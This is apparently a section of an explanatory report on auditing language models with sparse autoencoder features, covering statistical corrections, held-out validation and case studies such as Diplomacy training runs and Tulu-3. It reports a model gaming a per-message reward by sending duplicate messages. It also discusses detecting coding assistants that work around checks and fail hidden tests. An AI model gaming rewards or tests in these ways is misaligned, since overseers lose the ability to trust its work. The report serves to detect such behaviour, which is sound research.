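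An auditor can also get a misleading result by trying several versions of a measure and reporting the most striking one. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, and reverse 68% of the real differences, by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts. They recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.

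## Do the features predict anything beyond the text they were found in?

An auditor who searches an SAE dictionary is searching tens of thousands of measures, so some will differ between two versions of a model, or rise during training, by chance. The best protection is to check whether a feature predicts something that was not used to choose it, such as the outcome of a task, a model's behaviour on new prompts, or the content of transcripts that nobody has searched. Social scientists would call this evidence of predictive or hypothesis validity.

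### How a search produces false findings

Suppose two versions of a model behave identically, and an auditor tests 65,536 features for a difference at the 5% level. On average, 65,536 × 0.05 = 3,277 features will falsely appear to differ. If instead 500 features do differ and the test detects 80% of them, the auditor will have 400 true findings and about 3,250 false ones.

Keeping only the largest gaps does not reliably exclude those produced by chance. If every feature fires independently in 10% of transcripts, and the auditor has 1,000 transcripts from each version, the largest chance gap will typically be about 6 percentage points. Selecting the largest gaps also exaggerates real ones, because a feature is more likely to be selected when chance has widened its gap.

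The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. With 65,536 features, each p-value has to be below 0.00000076, which in this example requires a gap of about 6.6 points, compared with 2.6 points for a single feature chosen in advance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

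p_(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

Here q is the share of false findings the auditor will tolerate. With q = 0.05, about one accepted finding in 20 will be false on average, provided the features aren't related in unusual ways. That is a reasonable standard for a list of leads.

Neither correction works if the auditor rewrites labels and changes thresholds after seeing the results, since nobody then knows how many tests there were. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes a related problem in experiments. If researchers develop their text categories from the experiment's own texts, a different random assignment of treatments could have produced different categories, so there is no fixed outcome for the treatment to affect. The paper's remedy is to develop the categories on one part of the data and estimate the effect only on the rest. Fixing the categories before reading any texts would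 also work, but researchers would miss important concepts.

A ready-made dictionary avoids part of this problem because its features existed before the audit. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the SAE's original training as the step that generates the hypotheses, and uses methods for testing many hypotheses at once. An auditor can therefore test a whole dictionary on all the transcripts, correcting for the number of tests. But if the auditor picks 20 features and writes new labels for them from those transcripts, the new hypotheses need to be tested on fresh data.

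Testing fewer hypotheses can more than make up for the smaller sample left by splitting the transcripts. With 500 of the 1,000 transcripts from each version held back, a Bonferroni test of 20 hypotheses requires a gap of about 5.7 points, compared with 6.6 for testing the whole dictionary on all the transcripts.

### The Diplomacy experiment

Yan and colleagues tested their features in more ways than most researchers do. Their transcripts came from two training runs on a game in which seven players compete for territory. Each run had 25 batches of 128 transcripts, and the model improved in only one of them. Most of the hypotheses came from 900 transcripts of the successful run.

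Each of the SAE's roughly 262,000 features got eight scores for how closely it followed the stage of training, one for each combination of four aggregation rules and two kinds of correlation. That made about two million scores in all. Yan and colleagues also grouped related features into "meta-features". The model was playing France, and one meta-feature, which combined four features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles, rose sharply at batch 13.

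The 900 transcripts all come from one run, so they can show that imperial role-play increased in that run, but not that training on Diplomacy generally produces it. Anything that drifts over 25 batches will correlate with the stage of training, and about 60% of the features had a positive correlation. A second successful run might have produced different habits.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues had language models summarise the transcripts in stages and propose hypotheses from the summaries. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment then rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged whether each one was worth exploring (helpfulness) and whether they could easily apply it to new examples (clarity). The last column of the table comes from a separate test with LLM judges, which used a slightly different set of hypotheses.

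| Source of hypotheses | Helpfulness | Clarity | Passed the judge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

In the judge test, three language models read two 250-token passages, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and predicted which came later (or earlier). They did this with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it made their answers significantly more accurate.

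The 90% is much weaker evidence than it looks because of how Yan and colleagues chose the passages. If a hypothesis predicted more of some behaviour late in training, they took the late passage from text where the feature was active and the early passage at random. Suppose royal titles were equally common throughout training. The late passage would still contain them, because it was selected for them, and the early one probably wouldn't, so a judge told that royal titles increase would choose correctly. The opposite hypothesis would pass too, because the early passage would then be selected for royal titles. Success therefore shows that the label fits the text, but is little evidence that the behaviour increased.

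Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both passages at random, which is a fairer test. Hypotheses from features then raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, compared with 8.0 under the original method. Hypotheses from LLM summaries raised it by 8.3 points under both methods. So the features seem to contain some information about the stage of training, but no more than the summaries do. The results don't include a separate figure for meta-features or the number of hypotheses that passed.

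The three pass rates are also hard to compare. A 35-point gain for one single feature has a p-value of 0.071, while a 34-point gain for a meta-feature has a p-value below 0.0001, which suggests that some hypotheses had far fewer usable pairs of passages. Meta-features also had an advantage because the labelling model had to describe each group in three to five sentences with quoted examples, which gave the judges more to look for.

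### Could people use the hypotheses?

In a second user study, 32 volunteers did a similar task and gave 277 responses across 18 hypotheses. The best SAE hypothesis, about dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy by 52 points. The worst, about negotiating in foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, partly because several pairs of passages contained no foreign language. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses helped, but only one of the six from LLM summaries did, and the worst of the six lowered accuracy by 48 points.

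The figures for individual hypotheses are very imprecise, because each hypothesis had about 15 responses and roughly half came from people who hadn't seen it. People who saw the hypothesis about building coalitions were 75% accurate, the same as getting six out of eight right. Someone guessing would do at least that well one time in seven.

The printed gains also don't account for how difficult each hypothesis's passages were. Each gain is the accuracy with the hypothesis minus about 48%, which appears to be the average accuracy for all pairs without one, so a hypothesis that happened to come with difficult passages would look harmful. Participants judged the same pairs with and without a hypothesis, so each hypothesis could have had its own baseline.

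Yan and colleagues conclude that even interesting features may be "worse than useless" to people. The study is too small to establish that for any particular feature, but it shows that expert ratings guarantee little. The developers rated the hypotheses from LLM summaries highest, and those did worst with both the judges and the volunteers. Short passages probably account for some of this, since readers can't see in 250 tokens that a player proposed peace just before attacking.

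### Repeated messages and a failed run

The study's best-supported finding is that the model had begun to repeat itself. The training reward included 0.02 points for each message the model sent during certain phases of the game, and SAE features showed that it had begun sending duplicates. While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that it had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both patterns without the need for judges or volunteers.

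They suggest that the habit of exploiting the reward had spread to a similar action. That is plausible, but a general tendency towards repetition would look the same. A training run without the message reward could help tell the two explanations apart.

SAE features also distinguished the successful run from the failed one before the rewards did. The two runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 features could identify which run a transcript came from with an AUC of at least 0.8. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen transcript from one run scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Most of the signal came from one feature, which fired when the model correctly used a tool to end a phase of the game. The model learned to do this only in the successful run.

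This is a useful diagnosis of what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the feature predicts failure. Yan and colleagues tested the classifier on held-out transcripts from the same two runs it was trained on, so any consistent difference between the runs, even in punctuation, would have let it tell them apart. To test prediction, they would need to fix a rule using some runs and apply it early in many others, before their outcomes were known. A simple count of successful calls to the tool might have given the same warning.

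### The prompt experiment

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours improved play. They gave an untrained model playing France a prompt describing ten of them, each with three example messages. Its average score was 43.65, 14.2% higher than the 38.20 the same model averaged with the standard prompt.

They describe ten games in each condition and report a t-statistic of 2.91 with a p-value of 0.006. With standard deviations of 8.06 and 2.24 and n games per condition, the statistic should be

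t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / n)

This gives 2.91 if n is 20 but about 2.06 if n is 10, which would put the p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold. Either the description of the experiment or the test contains an error.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the SAE's hypotheses. The prompt contained 30 example messages, which might have helped no matter what headings they appeared under. Two of the ten behaviours, focusing on Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses that the study elsewhere attributes to LLM summaries. A better comparison would have given the control group equally long advice with examples chosen at random.

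### Predictions on texts held back from the search

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) tests hypotheses on texts that were not used to find them. Its method, HypotheSAEs, trains a small SAE on embeddings of the texts under study. It then selects features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model label them. Another language model reads the held-out texts and marks which ones fit each label, so the test applies to the hypothesis as worded rather than to the feature behind it.

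One method used text features to propose 20 hypotheses about each of three outcomes: which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in Congress belonged to. After a Bonferroni correction, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant on the held-back texts. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. The three competing methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant hypotheses.

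The hypotheses also added to what researchers already knew, which is evidence of incremental validity. Lists of phrases from an earlier study predicted the party of a speaker in Congress with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

Most of the individual effects were small. Each significant headline hypothesis had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, so none predicted much alone. The held-back texts also came from the same collections as the others, so the results may not carry over to another website or a later Congress.

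A short result in the same paper shows how much depends on the label. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without some property. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − φ

φ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(label doesn't apply), P(feature inactive))

Precision here is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. Suppose a "works around a check" feature activates in 5% of sessions, and code from those sessions fails hidden tests 30 percentage points more often than code from other sessions. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.8, φ is about 0.21. Subtracting 21 points from the 30-point gap shows that sessions fitting the label must fail at least 9 points more often than the rest. If recall falls to 0.6, φ rises to 0.42, which exceeds the gap,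 so the behaviour named in the label might not predict failures even though the feature still does.

### Predicting what people prefer

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses. Developers train models on these choices. The SAE learned only 32 features for each of seven datasets, with an average of four active per pair of responses. These features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model (a language model trained to predict the choices directly).

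Some annotators had written why they chose a response, and the SAE never processed these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it found a match 33.3% of the time. The judge was therefore fairly lenient, but the difference is large.

In a stronger test, researchers used a feature to choose which training examples to change. The feature was refusing a request, which lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. The examples where the feature was strongest often paired a proper refusal with an unsafe answer, and users had tended to choose the unsafe one. The researchers reversed the choice in the top 1,000 of these examples and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy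 on a separate safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. The feature had therefore found examples that affected what the reward model learned, although a simple search for refusals might have found many of them too.

A feature can also predict choices for a reason that its label doesn't describe. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so the annotators may just have disliked irrelevant answers. A dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

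### A test on new prompts

The Tulu-3 case study by Jiang and colleagues has a stronger design than the Diplomacy tests, because it used a pattern in training data to predict how a model would behave. In a sample of 10,000 examples from Tulu-3's public training data, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response. An LLM asked to find correlations missed this pattern.

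Many answers to maths problems in the examples contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The developers had instructed the model that generated the data to write this. Jiang and colleagues then asked whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, and which features of a prompt would trigger it.

They generated new maths and coding problems, varying whether each had one part or several and whether it involved a character, as in a typical word problem. Tulu-3 used the phrase when problems had several parts and a character, even in some coding problems, and used it less when they had a single part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained from the same base model on different data, never used it.

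The prediction could easily have failed, because the phrase might have been too rare in the training data to affect the model, or Tulu-3 might have used it only in maths. The result also doesn't depend on the SAE or its labels, because anyone can search the responses for the phrase. The comparison with Llama makes the training data the likely source, but retraining Tulu-3 without the examples that contain the phrase would test this most directly.

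### Applying this to an audit

An auditor comparing two versions of a model could combine these methods as follows:

1. Divide the transcripts at random before looking at any results, keeping related ones together. If several transcripts come from the same task or user, they should go in the same half. For a claim about training in general, the auditor needs to hold back whole training runs.
2. Search the first half freely, rewriting labels and trying different thresholds, then choose a limited number of hypotheses.
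3. Write down each hypothesis, its expected direction, and how to measure it.
4. Test every hypothesis once on the second half, correct for the number tested, and report the failures too. The size of each difference should also come from this half.
5. Where possible, test the surviving hypotheses on new prompts written to trigger or prevent the behaviour.

If a hypothesis fails on the second half of the transcripts and the auditor adjusts the threshold in response, that half has become part of the search. The auditor then needs new transcripts to test the revised hypothesis.

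In step 4, the auditor should measure the behaviour without using the feature that suggested it. Otherwise, the second half can confirm that the feature fires more often in the new version, but not that the behaviour in its label is more common. For workarounds, people could read the held-back transcripts and mark any they find, or the auditor could run the assistant's code on tests the assistant has never had access to. If sessions that score high on the feature fail those tests more often than others of similar length and difficulty, the feature predicts something beyond the text. The auditor would still have to read some of the sessions before interpreting the failures as workarounds, since the feature might also fire when a task has gone badly.
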